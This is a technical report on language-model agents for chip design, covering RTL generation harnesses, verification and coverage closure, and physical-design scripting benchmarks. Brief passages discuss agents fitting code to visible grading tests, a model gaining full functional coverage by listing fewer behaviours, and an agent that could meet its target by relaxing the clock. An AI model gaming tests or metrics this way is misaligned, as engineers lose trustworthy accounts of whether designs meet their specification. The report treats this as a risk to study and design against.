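The coordinator consists of scripts that also call Claude 4 Sonnet. It records which errors appeared and which repairs failed, and adds this history to the generator's next prompt. If the same failure persists for several rounds, it discards the code and has the generator start again. This happened with a module that detects irregular clock intervals. The generator kept writing code that compared intervals before it had measured the first one. After two restarts, the generator added a flag that delays the comparison, and the design passed.

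ACE-RTL runs five copies of this loop at once, each for up to 30 rounds, and stops when one passes. Running five copies instead of one cut the average number of rounds from 11.3 to 4.1. It used only 12% more tokens, because prompts stay short when the history is short.

The next table shows results on four kinds of CVDP task. MAGE is an earlier multi-agent harness, which Deng and colleagues ran once with Claude 4 Sonnet and once with their own generator. They count a task as solved if any run solved it. Liu and Yu object that this differs from pass@1, and it does raise every system's score somewhat.

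| Task | Problems | Claude 4 Sonnet alone | Specialist alone | MAGE with Claude | MAGE with specialist | ACE-RTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete unfinished RTL | 94 | 39% | 40% | 45% | 47% | 81% |
| Write RTL from a specification | 78 | 51% | 53% | 54% | 55% | 96% |
| Modify RTL | 55 | 49% | 67% | 51% | 71% | 91% |
| Find and fix a bug | 35 | 54% | 57% | 60% | 63% | 91% |
| Average of the four | | 49% | 54% | 52% | 59% | 90% |

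The specialist beat Claude by 18 points at modifying RTL but by only 1 to 3 points on the other tasks, and the pattern inside MAGE is almost identical. The specialist's training seems to have helped mainly where the exercises resembled the test, since many of them required adding a missing feature to a module.

Deng and colleagues also tested ACE-RTL with parts removed. Even without the coordinator, the loop beat the generator alone. Adding the history of earlier attempts gave the largest further gain, and adding restarts also helped. When they replaced the specialist with Claude 4 Sonnet, so that a general model did all the work, the system still performed well, but not as well as the full ACE-RTL. The specialist therefore contributed something the loop could not, at least compared with a general model from May 2025.

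### Taking the specialist out

Within five months, NVIDIA had published two tests without a separate specialist. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, June 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.3 for everything. Three of its four authors had also worked on ACE-RTL. Their agent keeps each design in git, which records successive versions of files. The agent edits the design, runs the benchmark's tests and saves the new version only if it passes.

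The agent solved every task in nine CVDP categories, VerilogEval, RTLLM and ChipBench, except for one ChipBench task whose test contradicts its specification. It needed two rounds for VerilogEval but 82 to complete all the unfinished RTL in CVDP, where only 3.2% of the tasks had passed after the first round. The runs used 210 million tokens, about 91% of which were repeated input that the model's provider had cached and charged less for. ACE-RTL had stopped after 30 rounds, so GPT-5.3's higher score could be due to more attempts as well as a better model.

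In July NVIDIA went back to ACE-RTL and used one general model for every role. It compared its own Nemotron 3 Ultra with Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2, open-weight models from two Chinese companies.

| Model | Alone | In ACE-RTL | In ACE-RTL, average of nine task types | Tokens per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 65.7% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 6,629 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 68.6% | 97.1% | 95.2% | 22,579 |
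| GLM 5.2 | 44.0% | 94.3% | 92.1% | 9,156 |

The scores in the first two columns are consistent with a set of 35 tasks, the size of CVDP's debugging category. If they are for that category, Nemotron beat Kimi by one task, and all three general models did at least slightly better than the original ACE-RTL, which had solved 32 of the 35 with its specialist.

On this evidence, general models have taken over the specialist's role in the agent. Nemotron 3 Ultra is a weaker example because it had received much of the specialist's training. NVIDIA says it trained the model on RTL exercises from the pipeline that Deng and colleagues built for their generator. The technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, also describes more than ten teacher models, each specialised in one domain, whose skills NVIDIA transferred to the general model. Specialist data may still matter a great deal even if a separate specialist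 model no longer does, but a general model trained on such data remains general.

Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2 are better evidence, because they come from other companies and finished an average of only 2 and 5 points behind. Their developers may also have trained them on a lot of Verilog, but presumably not to win this comparison.

NVIDIA made the agent, the benchmark, the earlier specialist and the winning model, and it published the results to promote that model. *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big* reports that Artificial Analysis, in an independent test of general ability, ranked Nemotron 3 Ultra first among open-weight models from US developers, a group that excludes Kimi and GLM. Nemotron's narrow lead on RTL therefore deserves some doubt. The conclusion that a general model can do the specialist's job is safer, because it would hold even if Kimi had won.

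### Tests that the agent can see

ACE-RTL and the GPT-5.3 agent both simulated each attempt with the same CVDP tests that determined their scores. In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, this helped their agent fix a decoder for a communication format. The agent had failed the last test for many rounds when Claude compared the expected outputs with the actual ones and worked out that the data needed a realignment that the specification doesn't clearly state. The next version passed. This is good debugging, but the agent took part of the design's requirements from the grading tests, which a model that answers once cannot do.

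Yu and colleagues warn that an agent in this position may fit its code to the visible tests instead of the specification. For example, an agent that stopped as soon as the four-bit counter passed its short test could leave the counter wrapping at 9. They recommend giving the agent one set of tests for debugging and grading it with another. SWE-bench, a software benchmark, already withholds its grading tests until the agent submits its answer.

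*ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) grades hardware agents with hidden tests, though on a harder task. The agent receives no specification. It can set the inputs of a simulated circuit and read the outputs, and it has six hours to submit a gate-level netlist that behaves the same way. It can check its work with simulators and Yosys. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, made 432 attempts at 18 circuits, and 58 passed every hidden test. Those two models did far better than the other four, but there were eight circuits that no model fully reproduced.

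Much of the difficulty must come from the missing specification, so these results can't be compared with the CVDP scores. But another 16 attempts scored above 99% and still failed at least one test. A rebuilt image decoder, for instance, might handle an uninterrupted stream but fail when the receiver pauses, a fault the agent would find only by testing that case.

### Model, harness and feedback

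Liu and Yu come closest to separating the contributions of the model, the simulation loop and the waveform search. On VerilogEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 81.4% of the problems in one attempt. It solved 98.3% in a loop with simulation but no waveform search, and 100% with the search. The older Claude Sonnet 4.0 reached 97.4% in the full system. The loop added 17 points, while the waveform search and the newer model each added less than 3. Neither had much room to add more because VerilogEval is easy, and the search tools mattered much more in Du and colleagues' harder tests. Liu and Yu's agent also had the benchmark's testbench to work with when it wrote its code.

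The design of the harness can matter as much as the loop. With the same specialist generator, MAGE solved 59% of problems across the four kinds of CVDP task, and ACE-RTL solved 90%. Part of this gap comes from the feedback, because MAGE had to translate CVDP's tests into another language and made mistakes. A harness that works well with one model may also work poorly with another. Liu and Yu found that MAGE did significantly worse with Claude Sonnet 4.5, largely because it couldn't reliably parse the newer model's output.

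The effect of model choice seems to depend on the feedback. Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2 scored 25 points apart on their own but only 3 points apart in ACE-RTL. Yubeaton and colleagues tested agents that did not see the grading tests, and scores ranged from 21% to 48% with identical instructions. Switching from the simple harness to the stricter one changed each model's score by at most about 5 points.

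Most of the rise from about 50% to over 90% on CVDP therefore probably comes from repeated attempts with feedback from the grading tests, provided the harness passes on that feedback in a usable form. None of these studies ran the same agent with and without access to those tests, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A real project may not have good tests until someone writes them, in which case the model's quality is likely to matter more than ACE-RTL's results suggest.

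Agents can probably gain something from checking their own work, too. In a small trial, *FinHardBench* (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex a simulator and asked them to write and verify three circuits for financial calculations. Both agents got all three right. Other models had failed in 16 of 18 single attempts at one of these circuits, which computes an average price weighted by trading volume. Each agent finished it in about a minute. But the agents used newer models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the simulator.

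## Verification: when a model also writes the tests

Most of the agents described so far used tests that the benchmark's developers had written. On a real project, engineers have to write the tests themselves. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people in the industry, found that verification takes roughly half of project time. An earlier edition, cited in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, found that a chip project has about 14 verification engineers and 12 design engineers at its peak, and that the designers also spend half their time on verification. Verification therefore takes the equivalent of about 20 of the 26 engineers, so a model that only wrote RTL would leave most of the work undone.

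### What a model writes for each task

Verification starts with a test plan, a list of the behaviours to check. For the four-bit counter, the plan would include returning to 0 on reset, holding the count when enable is low, and what happens after 15. A language model can draft this plan from the specification.

The testbench implements the plan in code and often includes a reference model that predicts the correct outputs. Large projects build testbenches in a standard structure called UVM, which has many parts that must fit together. According to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, language models are still unreliable when they write UVM code freely, and the best systems have them fill in templates.

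Suppose a counter must stay at 15 instead of returning to 0, which makes it a saturating counter. A model could write this assertion:

```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
  (en && count == 4'd15) |=> count == 4'd15);
```

The symbol `|=>` means "then, one clock cycle later". Simulators and proof engines can both check assertions that use it. Models learned the syntax early. Liu and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong cite a test with 81 assertions in which 98.8% of GPT-4's answers were valid code, compared with 88.9% at best for ChipNeMo-70B. But valid code can still express the wrong requirement.

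Coverage closure means running tests until they have exercised every targeted behaviour. Code coverage counts the lines, branches and signal bits the tests have exercised, and functional coverage counts the behaviours on a list. The short counter test from the start of the report runs every line and branch of the design, but the upper two bits of the count never change. *Specification-Grounded Adaptive Triage and Formal Invariant Exclusion Synthesis for Autonomous Silicon Coverage* (Mohan, 2026) says that random tests quickly reach 80% to 85% coverage, and that engineers then need weeks to months for the rest. An agent can do this work in the usual loop of reading the coverage report, writing a test for a gap and running it.

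In debugging, the model produces a diagnosis and often a repair, as in the accumulator example. Diagnosis is harder when a model also wrote the test, because the fault may be in the test instead of the design.

### UCAgent

*UCAgent* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does most of these tasks for one module at a time, from writing the test plan to diagnosing bugs, but doesn't write SystemVerilog assertions. The researchers ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Plus, none of which is a hardware specialist.

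UCAgent divides verification into 31 stages, and a program checks the output of each stage before the agent can continue. The agent writes its tests in Python because models are trained on far more Python than SystemVerilog. One large public collection of code holds 178 gigabytes of Python but less than one gigabyte of SystemVerilog. The agent has to give every behaviour in the plan a label and use the same labels in the coverage goals and the tests. Without this rule, Qwen changed "overrun" to "overflow" between two stages and added an underrun case that the design didn't have. The checker catches a missing or invented label, but it can't check whether the description under a label is correct.

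| Module | Lines of code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UART (serial port) | 268 | Code coverage mostly 70–80% |
| Floating-point unit | 572 | Code coverage mostly 70–80% |
| Integer divider | 1,024 | Code coverage above 97% with all three models |
| Part of an instruction cache | 3,483 | Code coverage 55–91%, depending on the model |
| Vector floating-point adder | 1,283 | Three previously unknown bugs |
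| Page table walker | 155,408 | Agent could not finish alone; with human help, 8 hours |

The first four modules took between 40 and 180 minutes each. Claude had the highest average code coverage, 85.9%, and Qwen the lowest, 74.7%. UCAgent measured functional coverage against a list of behaviours that each model wrote itself, so a model could raise its functional coverage by listing fewer behaviours. GPT-5 reached 100% functional coverage every time, but its lists averaged 73 behaviours, while Claude's averaged 137.

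The three bugs are the best evidence that UCAgent is useful. Claude found them in a module that nobody had verified before, and they concerned special values in two 16-bit number formats. However, Wang and colleagues don't compare UCAgent with engineers, random tests or another agent, and they didn't plant faults to see how many it would miss.

The divider shows how a model's own knowledge limits its tests. Dividing −2³¹ by −1 should give 2³¹, which is one more than the largest signed 32-bit number. The RISC-V standard defines what the hardware must output in this case, but Qwen repeatedly wrote a test that expected something else. The divider was correct, so the test failed and the mistake was visible. If Qwen had also written the divider, it might have made the same mistake in both.

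### What 100% coverage means

Mohan, an engineer at Google, reports coverage of 99.3% to 100% with a system called ARGUS. ARGUS groups thousands of missed coverage points by likely cause, so that an unnamed language model can write one test for many of them. It also looks for points that no legal input can reach and excludes them from the count. For example, a 128-row memory needs only seven address bits, so the upper nine bits of a 16-bit address never change.

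| Design | Coverage points | Reached by tests | Excluded as unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| UART | 1,982 | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| I2C bus controller | 3,906 | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| AES encryption core | 19,147 | 78.5% | 21.5% |
| Data-layout block of an AI chip | 7,970 | 65.4% | 34.6% |

All four designs count as 100% covered, although the tests reached less than two thirds of the points in the last one. The baseline, a simple loop that asks a model about each gap separately, reached 43.6% on the UART and 62.7% on the AES core. Excluding unreachable points is normal practice, but a wrong exclusion can permanently hide an untested behaviour. Mohan checked all 21,071 exclusions in the main tests and reports no errors. No one has independently repeated that check, and two of the five main designs are not public.

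Even complete coverage shows only that the tests reached a state. In *Independent Data-Integrity Verification for LLM-Driven Functional Coverage Closure in Hardware Design*, Vedantam (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to fill the coverage gaps on three small designs. Coverage started at 91.7%, 88.9% and 67.4% and reached 100% within eight rounds in all 12 logged runs. One of the slower runs cost about $0.50. But Vedantam had no baseline and checked the data in only one of the model's tests. The paper also cites a benchmark in which frontier models wrote inputs from a specification, and only 15.7% to 21.7% of those inputs passed against a correct design.

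People make mistakes in tests too. Vedantam's own testbench for a buffer between two clocks timed some reads by the wrong clock. The testbench had been in use for more than 50 days before a separate monitor, which tracked the data itself, exposed the fault.

### BEHAVE

In *BEHAVE*, Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) had agents write both a design and the reference for checking it. Given only a specification, the agent writes the RTL, a testbench and a behaviour model, which is a program that computes the correct outputs but not the clock cycle in which each appears. The testbench compares the RTL with the behaviour model, and the agent revises both.

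Leaving out the timing matters because a specification often allows different delays, so one correct design may produce a result after three cycles and another after five. A test that compares outputs cycle by cycle would reject one of them. When the task requires one result per input, the testbench can instead record the inputs the design accepted and compare the design's results with the behaviour model's predictions.

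After the agent finishes, an evaluator compares the RTL and the behaviour model separately with a hidden, human-reviewed reference. It tries random inputs first, then uses a solver to find inputs that reach untested branches. The table shows the results on 60 new tasks from fields such as cryptography and signal processing. The last column is the share of RTL lines that the agent's own testbench ran, and failed or missing submissions count as zero.

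| Model | Correct RTL | Correct behaviour model | Line coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.3% | 83.3% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained on hardware tasks | 75.0% | 75.0% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.3% | 73.3% | 89.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.3% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55.0% | 56.7% | 59.1% |

Training on hardware tasks raised the small Qwen model's RTL score by 20 points, enough to outscore two general models but not the best two. The pattern was the same on the Verilog benchmarks, where specialist training helped small models most.

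Wu and colleagues also compared methods, using GPT-5.6 Luna throughout. Writing a behaviour model alongside the RTL produced more correct designs than writing RTL alone, and did about as well as the multi-agent systems MAGE and ChipMATE at a lower cost. Replacing the agent's testbench with the evaluator's test generator raised the success rate further and reduced the cost. The generator still compared the agent's RTL with the agent's own behaviour model, not with the hidden answer, so the improvement came from better test inputs and comparison.

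### The same misreading in the design and the test

Suppose a specification asks for a four-bit saturating counter. A model misreads this as a wrapping counter and writes the RTL from the first example, which returns to 0 after 15. The correct line would have been:

```verilog
else if (en && count != 4'd15) count <= count + 4'd1;
```

The same model then writes the test. It resets the counter, sets enable high, waits for 16 clock edges and checks for the value it expects:

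```verilog
repeat (16) @(posedge clk);
#1 if (count === 4'd0) $display("PASS");
```

| Clock edges after reset | Specification | Model's RTL | Model's test expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

A 4-bit counter might record failed password attempts and lock a device at 15. If the counter wraps to 0 instead of stopping at 15, a sixteenth failed attempt unlocks the device. A test that treats the wraparound as correct will still pass. Coverage won't reveal the error either, because the test has run the counter through all 16 values and switched every bit both ways.

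Mutation testing would not help either. This method uses a program to make small changes to the RTL and check that the tests reject the changed versions. If one change made the wrapping counter saturate, the test would reject the only correct design, and the program would count that as a success.

*Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) describes a model that misread a benchmark problem. The problem required a circuit to detect any change in a signal, but the model built one that detected only changes from 0 to 1. Misread specifications caused most of the errors in that study that did not come from gaps in the models' knowledge of RTL.

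A test gives more protection when its errors are independent of the design's. Suppose 5% of designs and 5% of tests are based on a misread requirement. If the misreadings are independent, the design and test are both wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If the design and test always share the same misreading, both are wrong in 5% of cases, and the test catches none of the errors.

The BEHAVE results suggest that a model's errors in its designs and in its behaviour models are far from independent. The trained Qwen model wrote 45 correct designs and 45 correct behaviour models for the 60 tasks, and both were correct on 44. It therefore got both wrong on 14 tasks, whereas independent errors would give about four (15 × 15 / 60). Only one of its 15 faulty designs came with a correct behaviour model to serve as a reference. Some tasks were probably hard for both, and two wrong answers can still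 disagree, which would warn an engineer.

A test can also copy an error from the RTL. *Spec2Cov* (2026), which describes a coverage agent tested on 26 designs, warns that showing a model the design code early can bias its tests and leave bugs undetected. Spec2Cov therefore withholds the code from the model until the coverage stage, while UCAgent provides it from the start.

### Independent references

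The most direct remedy is to take the expected answers from a source other than the model. For the AES core, Mohan used published test values from NIST, the US standards institute. If the model had misunderstood AES, its core would not have produced those values. Standards and existing software provide similar references for arithmetic, compression and communication protocols, but a company's new control block usually has none.

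A second model, or the same model in a separate conversation, can write a reference instead. Wu and colleagues did this when they created new training tasks. One copy of the model wrote the specification and a behaviour model, and another copy wrote its own behaviour model from the specification without seeing the first one. Comparing the two behaviour models catches slips, but two copies of one model may make the same mistake, such as taking "saturating" to mean "wrapping". Models from different companies should share fewer errors, though they have learned from much of the same public text. None of these studies measured how often such models misread the same sentence.

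Sometimes both readings are legitimate. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) describes a circuit that collects eight bits and then signals that its output is valid. The specification allowed the signal in the same cycle as the eighth bit or one cycle later, but the official test accepted only the later one. Comparing two references alerts an engineer to this ambiguity only if they disagree, and they may agree by chance.

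### Formal checks

A formal equivalence engine comparing the wrapping counter with a trusted saturating one would immediately report that, when the count is 15 and enable is high, the wrapping counter goes to 0 while the saturating one stays at 15. But if an engineer compares the wrapping RTL with the netlist that Yosys made from it, the engine proves that they match, even though both are wrong. Equivalence checking works well for showing that synthesis or a later repair hasn't changed a circuit's behavior. It can find a misread specification only if someone supplies a correct reference, and its ordinary form also requires both circuits to produce their results in the same cycles.

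Proving assertions has a similar limit. The saturating assertion above would fail on the wrapping counter, and the engine would show the exact inputs that break it. But a model that misread the specification would instead write an assertion that 0 follows 15, and the engine would prove it for every input. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* notes that an assertion derived from faulty RTL may be provable on that RTL. An assertion can also be true because its condition never occurs. For example, the engine would prove any assertion about what a four-bit counter does after it reaches 16, because the counter's highest value is 15.

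Proof engines also scale poorly to designs with many register bits. They work best on small control blocks and limited questions, such as whether a signal can ever change.

### Human review of the specification

Someone who knows what the chip is for can catch the misreading in the test plan, before there is any code. If the plan says in plain English, "After 15, the counter returns to 0", the engineer who asked for a saturating counter should see the mistake quickly. It is harder to notice in a testbench. UCAgent can pause after any stage for such a review. *Agentic AI-based Coverage Closure for Formal Verification* (2026), whose agents raised formal coverage by 10% to 20%, also has a stage where people decide which assertions to keep.

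Human review is limited by the reviewer's attention. Claude produced 268 coverage goals for the UART, one for every line of its code. A reviewer who has to approve thousands of these for a whole chip will probably start to skim, which makes it easy to miss a wrong entry that looks plausible. Reviewers also tend to check what is on the list, so they may not notice a requirement that the model left out.

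I think the best use of an engineer's time is to write or closely check a few expected results for the requirements where an error would do the most damage, and let the model write the rest. This doesn't remove the risk that the design and the tests share a misreading of the specification, but it means a person has read the specification for the most critical requirements.

### Which work has moved to general models

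General models can now draft the test plan, write tests and assertions, choose which coverage gap to target next and suggest why a test failed. In UCAgent, models without hardware training did all of this except write assertions, though they worked within a great deal of fixed structure. Specialist training may still help with assertions. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* describes a study in which small models trained on assertions beat GPT-4o, but GPT-4o is now an old model.

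Simulators still determine what a design does in a given test, coverage tools count what the test reached, and proof engines establish what holds for all inputs. Language models have not replaced any of these, and the BEHAVE comparison suggests that conventional methods are still better at generating some of the tests. Neither language models nor conventional tools can guarantee that the specification has been understood, which still depends on people or on a reference they trust.

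Companies seem to be adopting AI in verification task by task. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of the 604 participants reported using it beyond pilot projects, most often for debugging, but only 9.0% called it broadly integrated. The survey also counted older machine learning as AI, so the first figure overstates the use of language models. It is too early to see a benefit in finished chips. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Harry Foster reports that only 5% of respondents on chip projects had first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. First-silicon success means that the first manufactured version was good enough for production. Foster doesn't attribute the fall to a single cause, but he points to the growing complexity of the systems that engineers have to verify.

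## From RTL to layout: tool scripts and physical design

Engineers turn verified RTL into a layout by running EDA engines from scripts. General models are much worse at writing these scripts than at writing Verilog, and in 2026 they still couldn't reliably take a design through every stage. They did better at choosing settings and positions for the engines to use, and at rewriting the engines' source code.

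### Commands that few outsiders have seen

An EDA script loads a design, sets its targets and starts each stage. Part of an OpenROAD script for the four-bit counter might look like this:

```tcl
create_clock -name clk -period 5 [get_ports clk]
initialize_floorplan -utilization 60 -aspect_ratio 1 \
                     -core_space 2 -site mysite
global_placement -density 0.7
clock_tree_synthesis
```

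The first command sets a target clock period of 5 nanoseconds. The second creates a square outline in which cells will fill 60% of the area, and the last two start placement and clock tree synthesis.

Anyone can read OpenROAD's manual and source code, but vendors of commercial engines generally reserve their manuals for customers. Most scripts for those engines belong to confidential chip projects, so a general model has had little chance to learn from either the manuals or the scripts. A model can also confuse similar commands in different engines and write a plausible line that doesn't work. For example, Synopsys's IC Compiler II has its own `initialize_floorplan`, but there the option is `-core_utilization` and the value would be 0.6 instead of 60.

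*PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 353 physical design tasks, 210 of which require scripts for commercial tools, and tests 11 models. The table shows pass@1 for three of the models. The repair scripts make small changes after routing, such as swapping a cell for a faster one.

| Task | Number | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook questions | 90 | 80.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
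| Finding the cause of a problem | 21 | 73.3% | 76.2% | 48.6% |
| Equivalence-checking scripts (Formality) | 22 | 81.8% | 72.7% | 40.9% |
| Repair scripts | 10 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Layout scripts (IC Compiler II) | 88 | 45.5% | 34.1% | 34.0% |
| Layout scripts (Innovus) | 90 | 42.2% | 36.7% | 25.6% |

The best models know the subject well but often can't write the commands correctly. In about 92% of the failed scripts, the model chose the right command but got an argument wrong or left one out. Giving GPT-5.5 five attempts instead of one raised its scores on the layout scripts to only 58.0% and 51.1%. Li and colleagues report that the scores come from a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the scores may differ somewhat from the results of running the scripts in the engines.

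They also write that GPT-5.5 did up to four times as well on layout scripts as the strongest open-source model, which they take to be a Qwen model that scored 9.1% and 11.1%. But they also class DeepSeek-Chat as open source, and GPT-5.5 led it by about 12 to 17 percentage points.

### Manuals, skills and tool interfaces

A model can use a manual to correct a wrong command argument. Retrieved documents helped ChipNeMo with easy Tcl scripts but not hard ones. An agent can also look up a command after the engine rejects it.

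A skill is a set of written instructions, often with example scripts, that an agent opens for a certain kind of task. Li and colleagues wrote a separate skill pack for each combination of engine and manufacturing process, such as Innovus with TSMC's 28-nanometre process. For each stage, the pack holds a reference script, advice on settings, a guide to diagnosing failures and notes on how choices affect later stages. Much of this comes from the experience of senior engineers and wouldn't be in a manual.

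Without the skills, Li and colleagues' agent failed early, at steps such as loading the design and floorplanning. With them, it produced layouts of a small processor, an encryption core and an Ethernet controller that met their timing targets and had no violations of the factory's rules. The encryption core had 303 violations after routing, but another round of optimisation removed them. However, the agent started with working scripts for each stage, so the engineers who wrote the skills deserve part of the credit. Li and colleagues also left out the check that the layout matches the netlist, which a real tape-out requires.

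A standard tool interface can reject a wrong argument before the engine starts. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), for example, lets a tool offer an agent a list of named functions with fixed inputs. Instead of composing a Tcl command and searching thousands of lines of output, the agent could call a function that returns the ten slowest paths in a fixed format. Someone still has to write the Tcl behind the function, but only once.

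*Progress and Roadmap Toward an Automated EDA R&D Engineer* (Ghose, Kahng and Pramanik, 2026) argues that such interfaces, along with memory and verification, now limit progress more than the models' raw ability does. An agent can get much of the information it needs, such as where a constraint came from, only indirectly through logs and reports. In *AI-Driven Portable Digital Design Flow*, Wang, Tanaka and colleagues put each commercial tool inside its own skill so that users can swap either the tool or the model. They chose this design because they consider language models good at writing hardware code but not yet reliable in the long flow from RTL to layout.

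### A small processor from RTL to layout

In *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?* (July 2026), Deng, Chen and colleagues tested whether general coding agents could take PicoRV32, a small open-source processor, through synthesis, physical design and repairs after routing. (GDS is the format of the layout file sent to the factory.) This is a different team from the one that built ACE-RTL. The agents used commercial tools and had to meet one of two timing targets. The team compared three agent designs and four general models, and recorded how many stages each agent completed, how good the design was, and how its quality compared with the time and money spent.

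Skills helped the agents understand individual tasks but didn't ensure that they finished the flow. A major source of failure in physical design was commands that didn't match the tool, especially Tcl commands that depend on the tool's version or on how it is running. For instance, a command that opens a window on the layout could work for an engineer at a screen but fail in an unattended run. An agent that learned the command from an old manual may be unable to tell whether the design or the command caused the failure.

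These results seem less favourable to skills than those in PDAGENT-BENCH, but the two are compatible. Li and colleagues' skills came with reference scripts for the particular engine and process, and a separate planning agent kept the stages in order. General advice on physical design would not help much with a command that has changed since the last release. The comparison suggests that a skill works best when a specialist keeps updating it to match the installed tools.

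Agents that made similar progress on the design differed in cost-efficiency by a factor of up to 141, so choosing an agent by its completion rate alone could be very expensive.

### How an error travels

An agent can complete a stage and still pass on output that ruins the next one. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) survey 115 agent systems from this point of view in *Agentic Electronic Design Automation*, and call each transfer between stages a handoff. The files that the layout engine receives must have compatible versions. An outdated constraint file, the wrong library version or an incomplete saved state can stop the run, cause timing violations or make the result impossible to reproduce.

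Suppose an engineer shortens the counter's clock period from 10 nanoseconds to 5. The agent runs synthesis with the new constraint file, but then loads a saved layout project that still contains the old one. If the slowest path takes 7 nanoseconds, the timing report shows 3 nanoseconds to spare, and the agent moves on, even though the signal is 2 nanoseconds late under the new constraint. A final timing check with the new file would catch this, but only after the agent has placed and routed the whole design using the old clock period.

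Each report in this example is correct for the files the engine had. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that success at one stage doesn't mean the result should be used in the next. They recommend recording the version and origin of every file an agent passes on, so that the agent can work out which later steps to repeat when an assumption changes.

Few systems have attempted the whole route from RTL to a final chip layout. In the survey, 63 systems start from human text such as a specification, 36 work within a single stage, and 16 turn one form of the design into another. Only one, *ChatEDA* (2023), has the whole route as its main task. This early agent used a specially trained model to split a request into steps such as synthesis, floorplanning and placement.

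Even without hidden errors, an agent is more likely to fail in a flow with more stages. In OpenLayout, Li and colleagues record whether an agent passes each of six stages: loading the design, floorplanning, placement, clock tree synthesis, routing and sign-off. If an agent passes each stage 90% of the time, and the stages are independent, it completes all six in about 53% of runs (0.9⁶). In the last column of the table, the agent can retry each stage once, with the same chance of success.

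| Success rate at each stage | All six stages, no retries | All six stages, one retry each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 78% |
| 90% | 53% | 94% |
| 95% | 74% | 99% |
| 99% | 94% | over 99.9% |

To finish 90% of runs without retries, an agent would need to pass each stage about 98.3% of the time. Retries are an easier way to reach the same rate, but they help only if the agent identifies the stage that caused the failure. If a cramped floorplan makes routing fail, for example, the agent has to revise the floorplan and repeat every later stage, because running the router again won't help.

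### Slow runs and no single pass mark

NVIDIA's GPT-5.3 agent could take 82 rounds over one set of CVDP tasks because small modules simulate quickly. If each round needed a one-day layout run, 82 rounds in sequence would take nearly three months. Ren, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgenticPD* that properly judging a choice at one stage requires a resource-intensive run through the full flow.

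Ghose and colleagues propose a series of checks that runs from fast and rough to slow and accurate. Suppose an agent has 100 ideas and a full layout takes 12 hours. Testing them all one after another would take 50 days. If ten-minute synthesis runs first reduced the list to ten, the total would be less than six days. But the quick estimate could discard the best idea.

Layouts are also hard to grade because two legal layouts may each be better in some respect, whereas a simulation can end in pass or fail. Ghose and colleagues compared five placements of the macros in Ariane, an open-source processor: one by people, two by commercial tools, one by OpenROAD's placer and one by an agent. Slack is the time a signal has to spare, so a negative value means the signal arrives late.

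| Placement | Wire length (mm) | Power (mW) | Worst slack (picoseconds) | Total negative slack (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4,681 | 832 | −88 | −46.8 |
| Commercial tool 1 | 4,057 | 852 | −154 | −196.5 |
| Commercial tool 2 | 3,994 | 830 | −144 | −127.9 |
| OpenROAD's placer | 5,297 | 836 | −165 | −223.4 |
| Agent | 4,424 | 832 | −81 | −32.7 |

The agent's placement has the best timing, but the second commercial tool's placement uses 10% less wire and slightly less power. A strict test would fail all five, because none meets the clock target. An agent whose only goal was positive slack could ask for a slower clock. Ghose and colleagues therefore want graders to check the fixed requirements first, then compare the quality of the designs that meet them, and consider the amount of computation last.

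*CLOSER-Bench* (2026), a pilot for a benchmark of the whole design flow, illustrates how much easier RTL tasks are to test than physical design. A frontier agent had reached the top score on the pilot's processor-debugging task, but the developers had not yet run their central experiment through full physical design.

### General models as placers and tuners

The agent that placed Ariane's macros used a vision-language model, a general model that accepts images as well as text. Ghose and colleagues gave it written principles, such as aligning macros with one another and placing them against the edge of the chip, instead of training it on chip layouts. On a second design, its placement again had the best timing but used more wire than the human placement or either commercial tool's. A conventional engine still placed the standard cells and routed the wires.

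Li and colleagues report a similar result in PDAGENT-BENCH. On five designs, a vision-language model with only 8 billion parameters, given their written advice, matched or beat seven specialised placers on timing, several of which are learned optimisers. In both studies the developers tested their own agent, but together the results are fairly good evidence that a general model with written advice can do a job for which researchers had trained specialised programs.

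General models will find it harder to show an advantage in tuning, because learned optimisers such as DSO.ai already do it well. ORFS-agent uses a general model, with no extra training, to read the results of OpenROAD runs and choose new settings. Ghose and colleagues report that it matched the quality of Bayesian optimisation, a standard search method, with about 40% fewer runs. Liu and colleagues give the numbers as 600 runs instead of 1,000. The saving is useful, but 600 runs would still be impractical for a large chip, and the comparison was with an open-source tuner, not DSO.ai.

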